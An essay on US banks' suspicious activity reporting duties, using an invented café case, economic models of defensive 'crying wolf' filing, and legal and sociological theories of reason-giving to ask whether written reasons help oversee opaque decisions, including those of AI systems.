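# Banking's reasons-giving requirements as a precedent for overseeing opaque AI decisions

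## What banks must explain, and to whom

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report in which a bank or other financial institution in the United States tells the federal government that certain transactions may involve crime, and why it thinks so. Most other countries have a similar report, called a suspicious transaction report. The US requirement comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its later amendments. Institutions send the reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that serves as the country's financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national body that receives such reports.

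Many of the reports concern money laundering, which means making criminal proceeds look like lawful income. A drug seller might deposit cash in a real shop's account, mix it with the shop's takings, and send the total abroad as payment for goods.

The SAR is one example of a reasons duty, a legal or supervisory demand that a decision-maker explain its decision in words. Banks have filed SARs for decades, and a growing number of the cases they write about now begin with a score from a machine-learning model. Their experience therefore bears on whether, for AI systems as well as banks, requiring written reasons helps outsiders understand decisions they cannot inspect or just leaves them with more files.

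### From transaction to report

US bank examiners, who inspect banks' records and controls for supervisors, work from a manual issued by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of the banking agencies. The manual's chapter *Suspicious Activity Reporting* divides a bank's work into five parts: spotting unusual activity, managing the resulting alerts, deciding whether to file a report, completing and filing it, and watching for activity that continues afterwards.

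An invented case shows how these fit together. A café has banked at the same branch for four years. When the owner opened the account, she told the bank to expect about $20,000 a month, mostly in card payments, and roughly that amount came in. Then, over six weeks, she makes fourteen cash deposits of between $8,200 and $9,700, totaling $126,000. Her card takings don't change. Within two days of each deposit, the café wires most of the money to a furniture wholesaler abroad that it has never paid before.

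The bank's monitoring software scores every account overnight. Simpler systems apply fixed rules, such as flagging any cash deposit above a set amount. Systems that the FFIEC calls "intelligent" compare an account with its own history and with a group of similar customers. On 3 April the café's score reaches 0.91, above the bank's threshold of 0.80, and the software raises an alert, which an analyst then closes or investigates. Most alerts are false positives. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems*, a review of the technology by Nie, Liu and Wang (2025), reports that the false-positive rate of traditional rule-based systems is often more than 95%.

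An analyst reads the café's account history and the notes from when the owner became a customer, searches the web, and has the branch ask the owner where the cash comes from. The owner says she has started catering for weddings and sends two invoices totalling $11,000. On 22 April the analyst concludes that the activity is suspicious and recommends a report. A compliance officer with authority over such decisions agrees. According to the FFIEC, the bank does not have to confirm that anyone committed the underlying crime, because investigation is the job of law enforcement.

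The legal test comes from *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. A bank must report a transaction, or a set of transactions, that comes to at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of the following:

- the money comes from illegal activity, or the transaction is meant to hide money that does;
- the transaction is designed to evade the requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act;
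- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is not the sort this customer would normally make, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts.

The words "has reason to suspect" extend the duty beyond what bank staff actually believed, so a bank cannot escape by failing to look. The last item on the list has an odd feature for a reasons duty, since the absence of an explanation is part of what triggers the obligation to write one. (A Senate bill of 2025, which the Office of Senator Kennedy announced, would double the $5,000 threshold.)

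The second item is also relevant to the café's deposits. Banks must file a separate currency transaction report when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, and splitting cash into smaller sums to avoid that report is an offence called structuring. But deposits close to $10,000 do not by themselves oblige a bank to file a SAR, as the agencies confirmed in FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). In the café's case, the analyst can also point to flat card sales, quick transfers abroad, and an explanation that covers less than a tenth of the money.

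The bank then has 30 calendar days to file, or up to 60 if it had no suspect when it detected the facts. As the FFIEC reads the rule, this period starts when someone has reviewed the activity and judged it suspicious. The café report is therefore due by 22 May, 30 days after the analyst's conclusion, rather than 3 May, 30 days after the alert. The bank must carry out the review within a reasonable time, which the FFIEC says depends on the circumstances.

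Most of a SAR consists of fields for names, account numbers, amounts and types of activity. The bank gives its reasons in the narrative, a free-text section describing what happened and why it is suspicious. FinCEN (2003) set out the standard elements of a narrative in guidance with worked examples: who, what, when, where, why and how the scheme operated. To explain why, a bank should describe as fully as possible what makes the activity unusual for this customer, considering what similar customers normally do. The FFIEC gives nearly the same advice in its manual's current appendix on SAR quality.

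One of FinCEN's model narratives resembles the café case. A grocer sent nine wires of $25,000 each to a building-supply company in Dubai while cash, cheques and money orders flowed into his personal and business accounts. The bank gave dates and totals, named the receiving account, compared the store's volume with that of similar shops nearby, and added that the state had not licensed the store to transmit money. FinCEN contrasted this with another bank's narrative, which it judged worthless and which read in full: "We believe this customer is structuring to avoid CTR filing." That sentence states a reason but gives no facts the reader could use to check it.

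### The suspicion, the flag and the decision

Someone who asks "Why did the bank report the café?" could want any of three explanations, and even a good one may not answer the question if they wanted another.

The narrative is meant to explain what the customer did to raise suspicion. The café took in $126,000 of cash that its card sales do not account for, in sums just under the reporting threshold, and sent most of it abroad immediately.

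Why the café was flagged depends on how the software works. Suppose its score rose mainly because of a newly registered phone and a run of logins after midnight, and the size of the deposits had little effect. The analyst found the cash pattern only because she opened the file in response to the alert. Her narrative can then be accurate, complete and useful to an investigator while leaving out everything that caused the alert. Someone who read it would expect the bank to catch the next café with the same deposits, but the bank may never look at that café if its owner has kept her old phone.

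Explaining the decision means saying why the analyst, having seen the alert and the facts, chose to file. The invoices may have been too small to account for the money. The bank may have a rule of thumb that cash just below $10,000 followed by a foreign wire is always reported to FinCEN. Or an examiner may have criticised the team last year for closing a similar case, and the team wants to avoid further criticism. That last motive leads to defensive filing, which means reporting activity that is not really suspicious to avoid blame for not reporting it. The narrative could be identical in all three cases. If the owner had produced invoices for the full amount, the analyst would probably have closed the alert, and that decision would have had no narrative.

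American rules cover the three very unevenly, but they are thorough on the suspicion. The regulation requires a bank to complete the SAR, keep the supporting documents for five years and give them to the authorities on request. Both FinCEN and the FFIEC consider that a narrative defeats the purpose of the report if it fails to describe the suspicious factors. These requirements apply only to cases that the bank files.

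For the flag, supervisors expect an explanation of the system as a whole. The FFIEC advises managers to document the filters and thresholds in their monitoring software, and to be able to explain them and show why they suit the bank's risks. Somebody independent should also validate the programming and check that the models detect suspicious activity. A bank that bought its software from a vendor and never examined the settings would not meet these expectations. But neither the regulation nor the FFIEC's advice on monitoring systems requires a bank to explain why one café scored 0.91 on one night. The manager could satisfy an examiner about the 0.80 threshold without knowing about the phone.

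According to the FFIEC chapter, banks should document the specific reason for filing or not filing a suspicious activity report. The advice on not filing is out of date, as a notice at the head of the chapter acknowledges. In the 2025 answers, FinCEN and the banking agencies wrote that they neither require nor expect a bank to document a decision not to file, and that a short statement is usually enough if the bank chooses to document one. If most alerts end in closure, the most common decision in the process is also the one for which a bank may owe no written reason. A model or an analyst that wrongly clears customers therefore leaves the least written record.

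### The readers, and the customer who is not one

The first reader of a bank's report is the FIU, which in the United States is FinCEN. FinCEN keeps the reports in a database and can both pass on single cases and look for trends across thousands of institutions. Finding trends requires consistent vocabulary in the narratives, so FinCEN asks banks to include certain key terms when they report particular schemes.

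Investigators read the same text for a different purpose. The criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service wants to know where to begin and does not expect banks to do its work for it, according to Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*. An agent looking into the café needs the wholesaler's account number more than the bank's theory of the crime. A report can therefore be valuable to an investigator while telling her very little about how the bank chooses what to report. The reverse is also possible, but few agents would probably complain that a bank had explained its selection methods poorly.

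The FFIEC calls the decision to file a suspicious activity report inherently subjective. It directs examiners to judge whether the bank has an effective process for making such decisions, using individual reports to test that process. If a bank followed its procedures and decided not to file, the examiner should not criticise it unless the failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. Examiners also generally should not dispute a bank's interpretation of the facts in a report's narrative. This restraint is reasonable, because an examiner who second-guessed every closed alert would push banks towards reporting everything. But it means that examiners, the readers with the most power over the bank, are instructed to look mainly at whether the steps took place and are consistent with each other.

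Internal auditors also read the bank's explanations. A 1992 statute named an independent audit function as one of four basic parts of an anti-money-laundering programme, along with internal controls, a compliance officer and staff training, according to FinCEN's (2026) proposal to rewrite the programme rules. Auditors can see closed alerts, model settings and other information that FinCEN cannot. Under the procedures in the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, examiners use the quality and extent of audit review to help decide which accounts to sample, and how many. The bank must also tell its board of directors that it has filed SARs, though a summary table is enough.

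Of these readers, only the investigators can find out whether the café was laundering money, and they do not automatically tell the bank what they learn. When Congress overhauled the law at the start of 2021, it called for more routine feedback among banks, regulators and law enforcement, which suggests it thought there was too little.

A bank may not disclose a SAR, or anything that would reveal that one exists, to the person it concerns, so the café's owner never sees the report. If she sues and subpoenas it, the bank must refuse and notify FinCEN of the request. Government bodies may not release it for private litigation either. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with the banking agencies, gives three reasons for the secrecy: disclosure could warn suspects and so damage investigations,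 deter institutions from reporting, and endanger the people who file reports.

The secrecy covers the suspicious activity report (SAR), not the events behind it. A bank may discuss a transaction's dates, amounts and parties with the customer, ask about the source of funds, or tell her that it is closing her account over suspected fraud, as long as it doesn't reveal a SAR. According to the joint statement, this holds even if a well-informed customer could guess that a SAR exists.

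So the owner's only chance to put things right is when the branch asks about the cash. If the analyst misreads her answer, or confuses her wholesaler with another firm of the same name, she cannot find the error in the narrative, and federal law protects the bank from civil liability for reporting her. She is best able to correct the stated reasons but, if the suspicion is sound, also has the most to gain from misleading whoever wrote them. Supervisors have chosen secrecy, so everyone who checks the narrative knows less about the café than its owner does.

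### Telling understanding from ritual

A duty to give reasons works if it gives readers the understanding that oversight needs, meaning that the stated reasons help them predict, test or correct the decisions. Records that satisfy a reviewer but don't help anyone do any of these things are ritual documentation.

One could test each part of the first definition by observation. For prediction, one could give an experienced reader a year of narratives and case notes from a single bank, show her fifty new alerts, and ask which ones the bank will report. If she does better than a colleague who has seen only the transactions, she learned something from the written reasons about how the bank decides. For correction, one could look for changes that somebody can trace to the reasons, such as a closed alert that an auditor reopened, a threshold that a manager moved, or a model that the bank retrained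 because the same false alarm kept appearing in the case notes.

A reason can be tested only if it could turn out to be wrong. FinCEN's model narrative about the grocer gives the range of individual deposits into the store's account as $4,446 to $9,729, but the same sentence gives the range for 22 of the 33 deposits as $9,150 to $9,980. Both ranges cannot be right, because the second has a higher maximum. FinCEN, which had sanitised real reports for publication, praised the narrative as well written and did not mention the discrepancy, which may have been introduced during editing. A reader can catch the error because the bank gave specific figures, which a statement like "We believe this customer is structuring" does not contain.

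Evidence that documentation is ritual has to show both that it satisfied the reviewer and that it produced no gain. In another narrative that FinCEN rejected, a bank in South Dakota had worked through the checklist in the SAR instructions from A to L, entering "N.A." for four of the twelve items. FinCEN commented that the bank had responded to the checklist but still failed to explain the nature of the suspicious activity. The report was bad, but it was not ritual documentation, because the reviewer noticed the failure. It would have been ritual if an examiner had accepted it just because all twelve items had answers.

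It would be more telling if someone could swap the "why" paragraphs for two customers without any reviewer objecting, or if files grew longer after each inspection while auditors found no more mistakes than before. It would be strong evidence if the reader in the prediction exercise did no better than her colleague and examiners had passed all of the bank's paperwork. Large numbers of reports, long narratives and clean examinations are easy to count, but they are compatible with either outcome.

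A single duty can also produce both useful explanations and boilerplate. The narrative about the café might give an investigator a claim she can test against the wholesaler's records, while the bank's explanation of its 0.80 threshold is boilerplate that no one has used.

### Two layers of opacity

An opaque system is a model or organisation whose outputs outsiders can see but whose reasons for those outputs they cannot see directly. Suspicious activity reporting involves two such systems, one inside the other.

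The inner one is the model. The analyst sees a score of 0.91 and has to work out or guess why. SHAP, a widely used software method that assigns each input a share of the credit for a score, would probably have pointed her to the new phone and the late logins. Nie and colleagues describe drafting systems that embed such attributions directly in the report. This might give investigators more information, but it also mixes the model's reasons for flagging an account with the grounds for suspecting its owner. A new phone may be a fair statistical reason to look more closely at an account. In a narrative explaining why the activity is suspicious, mentioning it reads like an accusation against the owner, though it mostly reflects the model and its training data.

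The bank, like its model, is partly opaque to the government. FinCEN receives the reports the bank files, but ordinarily doesn't see the alerts the bank closed or the settings that determined which accounts came up for review. Examiners can ask for both, but they look only at samples, and only at intervals. An official who reads the café narrative is reading the bank's account of a case it found using a model it may not fully understand.

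A government overseeing the developer of an advanced AI system would be in much the same position. It could observe what the system does and demand a written explanation from the company, which would rely on imperfect tools to find out what to write. The parallel is limited because a bank examiner can question an analyst about a file, and an investigator will sometimes discover what the café was really doing with the money. Even with those advantages, banking requires much more written explanation for a report than for the model that selected the case. A bank must give reasons in every report it files, but for the model, supervisors look for a general account of the settings and a sign that somebody independent has tested them.

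## Theories of why required reasons inform or become empty

A bank can expect a fine if it fails to report a customer whom prosecutors later convict, but it can usually expect no penalty for reporting an innocent one, because no agency penalises false alarms. The economist Előd Takáts built the first formal model of money laundering enforcement around this imbalance. Economists still call the result "crying wolf", his term for it, after the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when the wolf did.

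### The crying-wolf model

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, models a bank, a government and a single money transfer that may be laundering. The bank first decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it gets a high or low signal of laundering, which is right more often than not. It then decides whether to report the transfer, and reporting also costs money. The government cannot see the signal, so it decides how hard to investigate based only on whether the bank filed a report. If it proves that the transfer was laundering and the bank had not reported it, it fines the bank.

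Takáts's argument depends heavily on what a bank cannot communicate. He assumes that a short report can't convey everything the bank knows about a customer, so the government learns only that the bank filed. He also assumes that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew, so the government can't avoid punishing a bank that had good reason not to file.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 in every 1,000 transfers are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The bank then gets a high signal on 116 transfers, of which 18 are laundering and 98 are innocent. The other 884 give a low signal, and two of them are laundering. If the bank reports only the transfers with high signals, a report raises the probability of laundering from 2% to about 15.5%, and the government can concentrate on those transfers. If the bank reports all 1,000, each report leaves the probability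 at 2%, so the government knows no more than if the bank had reported none.

The size of the fine determines which of these happens. When it is very low, the bank would rather risk paying it than spend money on monitoring. In a middle range, the bank monitors and reports only high signals. Above that range, the bank reports everyone, because the fine is too large to risk even on a low-signal customer who is unlikely to be a launderer. Takáts calls this pattern an "Information Laffer curve", after the curve that relates tax rates to tax revenue. As fines rise, successful prosecutions first increase and then drop back to where they started. With the figures above, his formulas give about seven times as many prosecutions in the middle range as at either extreme. Society is worst off with the highest fines, because the bank then pays for monitoring and filing from which the government learns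 nothing.

Takáts therefore first proposes lowering fines. He argues that excessive penalties distort what banks tell the government, and that the very high penalties economists often recommend for crime do not suit banks, which in this system are informants rather than criminals. He also suggests a safe harbour, a period in which supervisors promise not to fine banks that report well.

His more unusual proposal is to charge banks a fee for each report. Every report makes all the others slightly less informative, and without a fee the bank that files it doesn't bear that loss. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to make each additional report more expensive, not to raise revenue. If filing is too cheap compared with monitoring, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor will also make it report everyone. Changing the fine can't solve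 this problem, but the fee addresses it by making filing more expensive. In the example, the middle range exists only if monitoring one transfer costs at most about eight times as much as filing one report.

The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government will investigate more serious crime harder, including among customers whom no bank reported, so a bank that fails to report is more likely to be caught and a smaller fine has the same effect. Takáts concluded that the increases in fines after the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 were intuitive but mistaken.

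### A simplified threshold

A simplified version of the model, which is not Takáts's own, reduces the bank's choice to one inequality. Assume that the bank has already monitored the customer, and that the government catches every launderer whom the bank fails to report. The bank then files when

p × F > c,

where p is the chance that the customer is laundering money, F is the fine for silence and c is the cost of filing. In other words, it files whenever p is greater than c/F. The table sets c at $2,000 and applies the rule to the 1,000 transfers above.

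| Fine for silence (F) | Bank files if p exceeds | Reports filed | Launderers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 2% | 116 | 18 (15.5%) |
| $500,000 | 0.4% | 116 | 18 (15.5%) |
| $1 million | 0.2% | 1,000 | 20 (2%) |
| $2 million | 0.1% | 1,000 | 20 (2%) |

A customer with a low signal has about a 0.23% chance of being a launderer, so the bank starts to report such customers once the fine passes $884,000. It then files 884 extra reports, two of which are about launderers. If the fine were $2 million, a fee of $3,000 per report would bring the bank back to its original 116 reports.

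Real monitoring scores are continuous, so a bank would move into over-reporting gradually, not all at once. Detection is also far from certain. If the government caught only one unreported launderer in ten, every threshold in the table would be ten times higher.

Takáts thought the American figures fitted his theory. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports from banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000, and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Meanwhile, federal money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This evidence is weak because it consists of a few annual totals, and prosecutors may have had other priorities after September 2001. Takáts offered his policy proposals as suggestions for debate because the data were so scattered.

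### What FinCEN's director saw

In *Remarks of William J. Fox* (2004), FinCEN's director told a seminar of bankers and lawyers that defensive filing was on the rise, often on the advice of lawyers or risk managers. He said that computer memory was cheap, but that the extra reports diluted the value of the rest and put information about people who had done nothing suspicious into a government database. He said there was empirical as well as anecdotal evidence for this, but gave no figures.

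Fox, like Takáts after him, blamed fear of enforcement, but he had criminal prosecution in mind as well as fines. A federal prosecutor in Mississippi had recently obtained a $40 million forfeiture from a bank in return for deferring a criminal case over its reporting failures. Fox said that if banks came to see prosecution as a routine risk, they would report anything unusual. He also thought that many people in compliance had badly misunderstood FinCEN's enforcement orders, which concerned failures of whole programmes. He said they might never have read the orders, or FinCEN might have written them badly.

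Fox mentioned another pressure that is not in Takáts's model. He had heard too many stories of examiners judging a bank by how many reports similar-sized banks had filed, which rewards filing itself. If each report gives the bank a benefit b, the inequality becomes pF + b > c, and when b exceeds c, the bank will file even on customers it is sure are innocent. Lower fines would not change that. Fox proposed clearer enforcement orders, which other banks could use as a "road map", and better training for examiners, but he did not propose cutting fines.

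### When a written reason carries information

In Takáts's model, a report contains no information beyond the fact that the bank filed it. An actual SAR also has a narrative, in which the bank could explain how suspicious it finds the customer. If banks did this, over-reporting would do much less damage, because investigators could set the weak reports aside. The argument that follows is an inference from Takáts's model, not one of his results.

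Suppose a bank files reports on the café from the earlier example and on a bakery that took in more cash than usual in December. The bank wants both reports to look serious. An examiner might criticize a narrative that admitted there was little to suspect, and such a narrative might protect the bank less if the bakery later proved to be a front. Suppose also that having a report taken seriously is worth $300 to the bank. The café narrative takes two hours and costs $120, because the facts are already in the file. Making the bakery look equally suspicious would take ten hours of searching for details and exaggerating them, and would cost $600. The analyst therefore writes a full narrative for the café and a thin one for the bakery. An investigator can then tell which case is stronger, but only because an impressive but empty reason would have cost the bank more than it was worth.

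Suppose that software can draft either narrative for a dollar. Both come out long and well organised, and an investigator who has learned to trust such narratives will be wrong about the bakery. Only the risk that somebody checks still deters the bank from filing an empty narrative. If examiners compare 2% of narratives with the underlying records, an empty one must cost the bank about $15,000 when they find it, or writing it will still be profitable. If they check 10%, about $3,000 is enough. Examiners have to check the facts, because both reports would pass a check on format and completeness.

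Cheaper drafting also lowers c. If filing cost $200 instead of $2,000, the bank in the table would report all 1,000 customers even at a fine of $100,000. Takáts warned that technology was likely to make reporting cheaper and so encourage crying wolf, and suggested higher fees in response. Evidence is needed to establish whether machine-drafted narratives have had this effect.

The argument fails if the bank doesn't want to make weak cases look strong. Supervisors could let banks mark a report as low priority without penalty, and banks might then do so honestly. Easier drafting also has benefits. The analyst could spend the hours she saves investigating the customer, and the wholesaler's account number is useful to an investigator however little effort it took to type. But the investigator can no longer infer from the effort behind a narrative that the bank was really worried.

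### Supervisors who can judge effort

Fines are a crude tool in Takáts's model partly because nobody can see how carefully the bank worked. *The Risk Based Approach in the New European Anti-Money Laundering Legislation* (Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro, 2008) adds a supervisor who can imperfectly observe the bank's care. The paper is about a 2005 European directive that moved away from fixed reporting rules and gave banks more freedom to design their own controls.

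In one model of money-laundering reporting, the number of useful reports equals the bank's effort plus a term for how easy the launderers are to catch. The bank knows both quantities, but the government sees only the total. When launderers are easy to catch, a lazy bank can still produce a modest number of useful reports and claim that it faces sophisticated criminals. The government rewards banks that produce many useful reports and has a supervisor investigate those that produce few. If the supervisor concludes that the launderers were easy to catch, the government fines the bank for slacking.

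The supervisor is right with probability r, which is more than one half. Employing one is worthwhile if the largest possible fine is greater than

qz / ((1 − q)(2r − 1)),

where q is the chance that the launderers are sophisticated and z is what the supervisor costs. Take q as one half and z as $100,000. A supervisor who is right 60% of the time is worth paying for only if the fine can exceed $500,000. For one who is right 90% of the time, the figure is $125,000.

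Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro conclude that good supervision can replace severe punishment, so the appropriate fine falls as supervisors get better at judging banks. This holds only if the cost of supervision rises more slowly than its quality. They assume a straight-line trade-off between supervision and fines instead of deriving one, so the direction of their result deserves more confidence than its size.

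Their formula also shows why documentation matters, although they do not discuss this. A supervisor judges a bank's effort largely from its files. If case notes record what an analyst considered and why she rejected it, they should make the supervisor's judgement more accurate. But if a bank can produce the same notes without doing the work, r falls towards one half, the accuracy of a coin toss, and no fine is large enough to make supervision worthwhile.

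### Ceremony and symbolic compliance

In these models, banks produce useless reports because it pays them to. Organisational sociologists have an explanation that doesn't depend on fines.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in a 1977 article, "Institutionalized Organizations", that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because the people around them consider those structures proper. Schools have certified teachers and hospitals have review committees partly because nobody would take them seriously otherwise. These structures may not suit the daily work, so organisations keep the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Everyone assumes that colleagues are acting competently and in good faith, and nobody inspects very closely because that would expose the gap. On this view, a bank might have a committee that approves SARs because respectable banks have one, while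 its analysts decide cases as they did before.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, made a related argument about inspection in *The Audit Society* (1997), which drew on the growth of auditing in Britain. Auditors can rarely examine an activity directly, so they examine the organisation's own system for controlling it, and organisations rearrange their work to leave a trail that auditors can follow. Power described much of the result as ritual that reassures outsiders. After a scandal, people tend to demand more audits without asking whether the earlier ones worked. The FFIEC instructs examiners to test a bank's process and generally leave its reading of the facts alone. These instructions look like an example of what Power described, but they could equally be a sensible way to use a small number of examiners.

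American civil rights statutes banned discrimination without making clear what employers had to do about it. In a 1992 article, Lauren Edelman argued that employers responded by creating visible signs of good faith, such as equal opportunity offices and written policies, which did not necessarily change whom they hired or promoted. In later work, she and her colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of compliance without asking whether they worked, which meant that employers had helped to decide what the law required of them.

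The word "suspicious" is similarly open to interpretation. Takáts thinks that lawmakers left it vague on purpose, so that neither launderers nor banks would know exactly what it covers. Edelman's research also suggests that professional advisers interpret vague rules. With Steven Abraham and Howard Erlanger, she found that personnel and legal professionals had exaggerated the danger of lawsuits over wrongful dismissal, which made their own advice more valuable. Fox similarly complained that lawyers recommended unnecessary filings and compliance staff misread enforcement orders.

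If banks file because of a fine, they should file less when it is lowered, which is Takáts's first remedy. But if the sociologists are right that filing marks a bank as responsible, that remedy would work less well, because the practice could survive for years after the original threat had gone.

One weakness of this account is that structures created for display can sometimes lead to real change, as Edelman accepted. A compliance officer whom a bank hires to impress examiners may still read the files and object to what she finds. The theory is also hard to refute without an independent measure of what readers gain from the records, because someone who expects ceremony can see it in almost any file.

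### The legal case for reasons

Lawyers tend to be more hopeful about reasons duties. One of their arguments is that a stated reason constrains later decisions. Frederick Schauer made this argument in a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons", and returned to the subject in *Thinking like a lawyer* (2009). He pointed out that a reason is normally broader than the decision it supports. Suppose the analyst writes that the bank reported the café because cash in sums just under $10,000 went abroad within two days to a company the café had never paid before. That reason also applies to other businesses, so if a bar does the same thing in June, the bank has to report the bar, explain how it differs, or admit that it no longer accepts the reason it gave in April.

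Schauer thought this commitment was real, though a good enough argument could override it. The commitment helps explain why legal institutions sometimes prefer to give no reasons. Juries usually return a verdict without explanation, and the US Supreme Court turns down most appeals without saying why.

A stated reason also gives people something to contest. Mashaw, in *Reasoned Administration and Democratic Legitimacy*, treats the demand for reasons as the crucial test of whether administrative action is lawful. In an article comparing American and European law, Mashaw argued that the usual justifications for reasons overlook their most basic function, creating democratic government. Mashaw also makes an argument from respect, quoted in Kochan (2026), that authority without reasons treats a person as "a mere object of the law or political power". Staszewski (2009), in *Reason-Giving and Accountability*,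 holds that a duty to give reasons can make officials accountable if their explanations serve the public and free and equal citizens with different interests could reasonably accept them.

Suspicious activity reports (SARs) fit these arguments badly. The café's owner never sees the narrative, so she can't contest it. The argument from respect doesn't support the narrative either, because she is treated as the kind of object Mashaw describes.

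The commitment could still hold, but only if somebody sees both the café's file and the bar's. FinCEN can't see the bar's file if the bank closes that alert, but an internal auditor or an examiner could compare the two and ask why the bank treated them differently. Without such a reader, the bank can contradict itself without consequence. It can also avoid committing itself by using vague language, such as "activity inconsistent with the customer's profile", which would justify reporting almost anyone.

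### What to ask about a model nobody can fully read

A regulator also has to decide what to ask about the software that raised the alert. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study this choice for algorithms in lending, hiring and medicine. In their model, a lender builds a complicated function that predicts who will repay. The regulator wants something slightly different, such as a smaller gap between racial groups or better predictions in a recession. She can take in only a simple summary of the function, a linear regression of the lender's predictions on a handful of variables.

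The regulator can ban complex models, so that the summary leaves nothing out, or allow them and set limits on what the summary may show. If she allows them, the lender follows her limits on the variables in the summary and does as it likes with everything else. Blattner and colleagues give the example of a manager who scores job applicants on whether they have a college degree and whether there are gaps in their résumés. If the company sees only how degrees affect the scores, it can control that effect, but the manager remains free to penalise gaps. If gaps are more common among women, the scores may still put women at a disadvantage.

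The main theorem covers cases where a lender and a regulator want different predictions for the same population. The lender prefers the function f, and the regulator prefers g. The theorem uses the squared error left over to measure how well a few variables can explain a function. Allowing the complex model is better for the regulator if and only if this error is smaller for the difference, f − g, than for g itself. A ban therefore makes sense when the two sides disagree strongly or in intricate ways, or when a simple model would do nearly as well. Otherwise, a ban reduces accuracy for both with little gain.

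A further theorem shows that the regulator does better when the summary includes the variables that best explain her disagreement with the lender. Most explanation tools instead pick those that best describe the model's average behaviour. If degrees vary more among applicants than gaps do, a general-purpose summary would include degrees and omit gaps, even though the manager and the company disagree only about gaps. When the concern is disparity between groups, the summary should include the variables that best predict group membership, even if they do little to predict who will repay.

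Blattner and colleagues tried this by simulating both lender and regulator, using 518 variables from about 300,000 American credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. Without constraints, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority ones. A general-purpose summary cut the gap to 0.9 points, and a summary aimed at the disparity cut it almost to zero, while predictions remained good. Forcing the lender to use a very simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made predictions considerably worse.

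An examiner could apply the same idea to the café's bank. If she asks what drives the alert scores on average, the bank may tell her about new phones and late logins. But if she suspects that the bank is lenient with profitable customers, she should ask how the score changes with the fees a customer pays, even if fees have little effect across all accounts. The FFIEC asks for a general description of settings, which is closer to the average description that Blattner and colleagues found less effective.

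Blattner and colleagues' result depends on two conditions that a written narrative does not meet. The regulator must know what she and the lender disagree about, and the summary must come from the model itself, so that the lender cannot lie in it. They also consider fining lenders for bad outcomes. They expect this to help, but the fines come late and the regulator cannot easily tell a bad choice from bad luck, so they would combine fines with limits on the summary.

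### Rival predictions

Stiglitz notes in *Bureaucratic Reasoning* that researchers have rarely tested official reason-giving, even though it is important in administrative law and legal "realists" have long doubted that it works. A rising number of suspicious activity reports would fit every theory above, so to distinguish between the theories, researchers need to know what became of the reports.

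A cut in fines would test Takáts's theory against the sociologists'. Takáts would expect banks to file fewer reports and investigators to be able to use a larger share of them. Meyer and Rowan's argument implies that little would change, at least for some years, because banks would keep the committees and templates that made them look responsible.

Better inspections offer another test. If an inspection only makes a fine more likely, it should mostly produce extra weak reports, as a higher F does in the simplified model. If inspectors can judge effort, as Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro suppose, useful reports should increase as well. Using Italian national data, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* that the increase in reports from inspections was not limited to low-quality ones, although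 dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues think Italian banks probably do cry wolf.

Researchers could test the theories about narratives by measuring whether more detailed narratives are more useful. If narratives are informative because they take effort to write, detailed ones should lead to more investigations while drafting is laborious, and that link should weaken once drafting becomes easy, unless supervisors check more facts. If narratives were ceremonial from the start, the link should always have been weak. To test Schauer's argument inside a single bank, a researcher could take pairs of customers with closely matching transactions, give the second file to an analyst some months after the first, and see whether the bank decides such pairs alike more often when it had to write down a reason for the first decision.

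## Experiments on people who must justify their decisions

Psychologists who study accountability define it as the expectation of having to give reasons to someone else. They usually give two groups of people the same problem and warn only one group that they will have to justify their answers. Philip Tetlock, who has run many of these experiments, told Beck (2017) in an interview that accountability nearly always influences how people decide, but not always for the better. The effect depends largely on when people have to give their reasons and what they know about the person who will hear them.

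### Reasons before and after a decision

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 participants about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the death penalty. Some expected to remain anonymous. The others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant. The experimenters told some of them that this person was liberal, told some that the person was conservative, and told the rest nothing about the person's views. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their positions on a rating scale, and half did so afterwards. All the participants knew from the start whether they would have to justify themselves.

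Coders then scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for "integrative complexity", which measures how many different considerations a writer recognises and how well the writer connects them. A participant who wrote only that execution is barbaric scored 1, while one who wrote that some crimes deserve death but worried about executing the innocent scored 3.

| Expected to justify views to | Average score, thoughts written before taking a position | Average score, thoughts written after taking a position |
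|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| A person of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability clearly made people's thinking more complex only when they wrote before taking a position and could not tell what the listener wanted to hear. When they had already taken a position, it made their thinking simpler, because they spent their effort defending themselves. Participants who wrote first and knew the listener's politics also moved towards the listener's views. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, they averaged 5.49 when writing for a liberal and 4.37 when writing for a conservative, compared with 4.80 for anonymous participants. The differences in complexity are modest, and they do not show that thinking became more accurate, since nobody could mark an opinion on the death penalty right or wrong.

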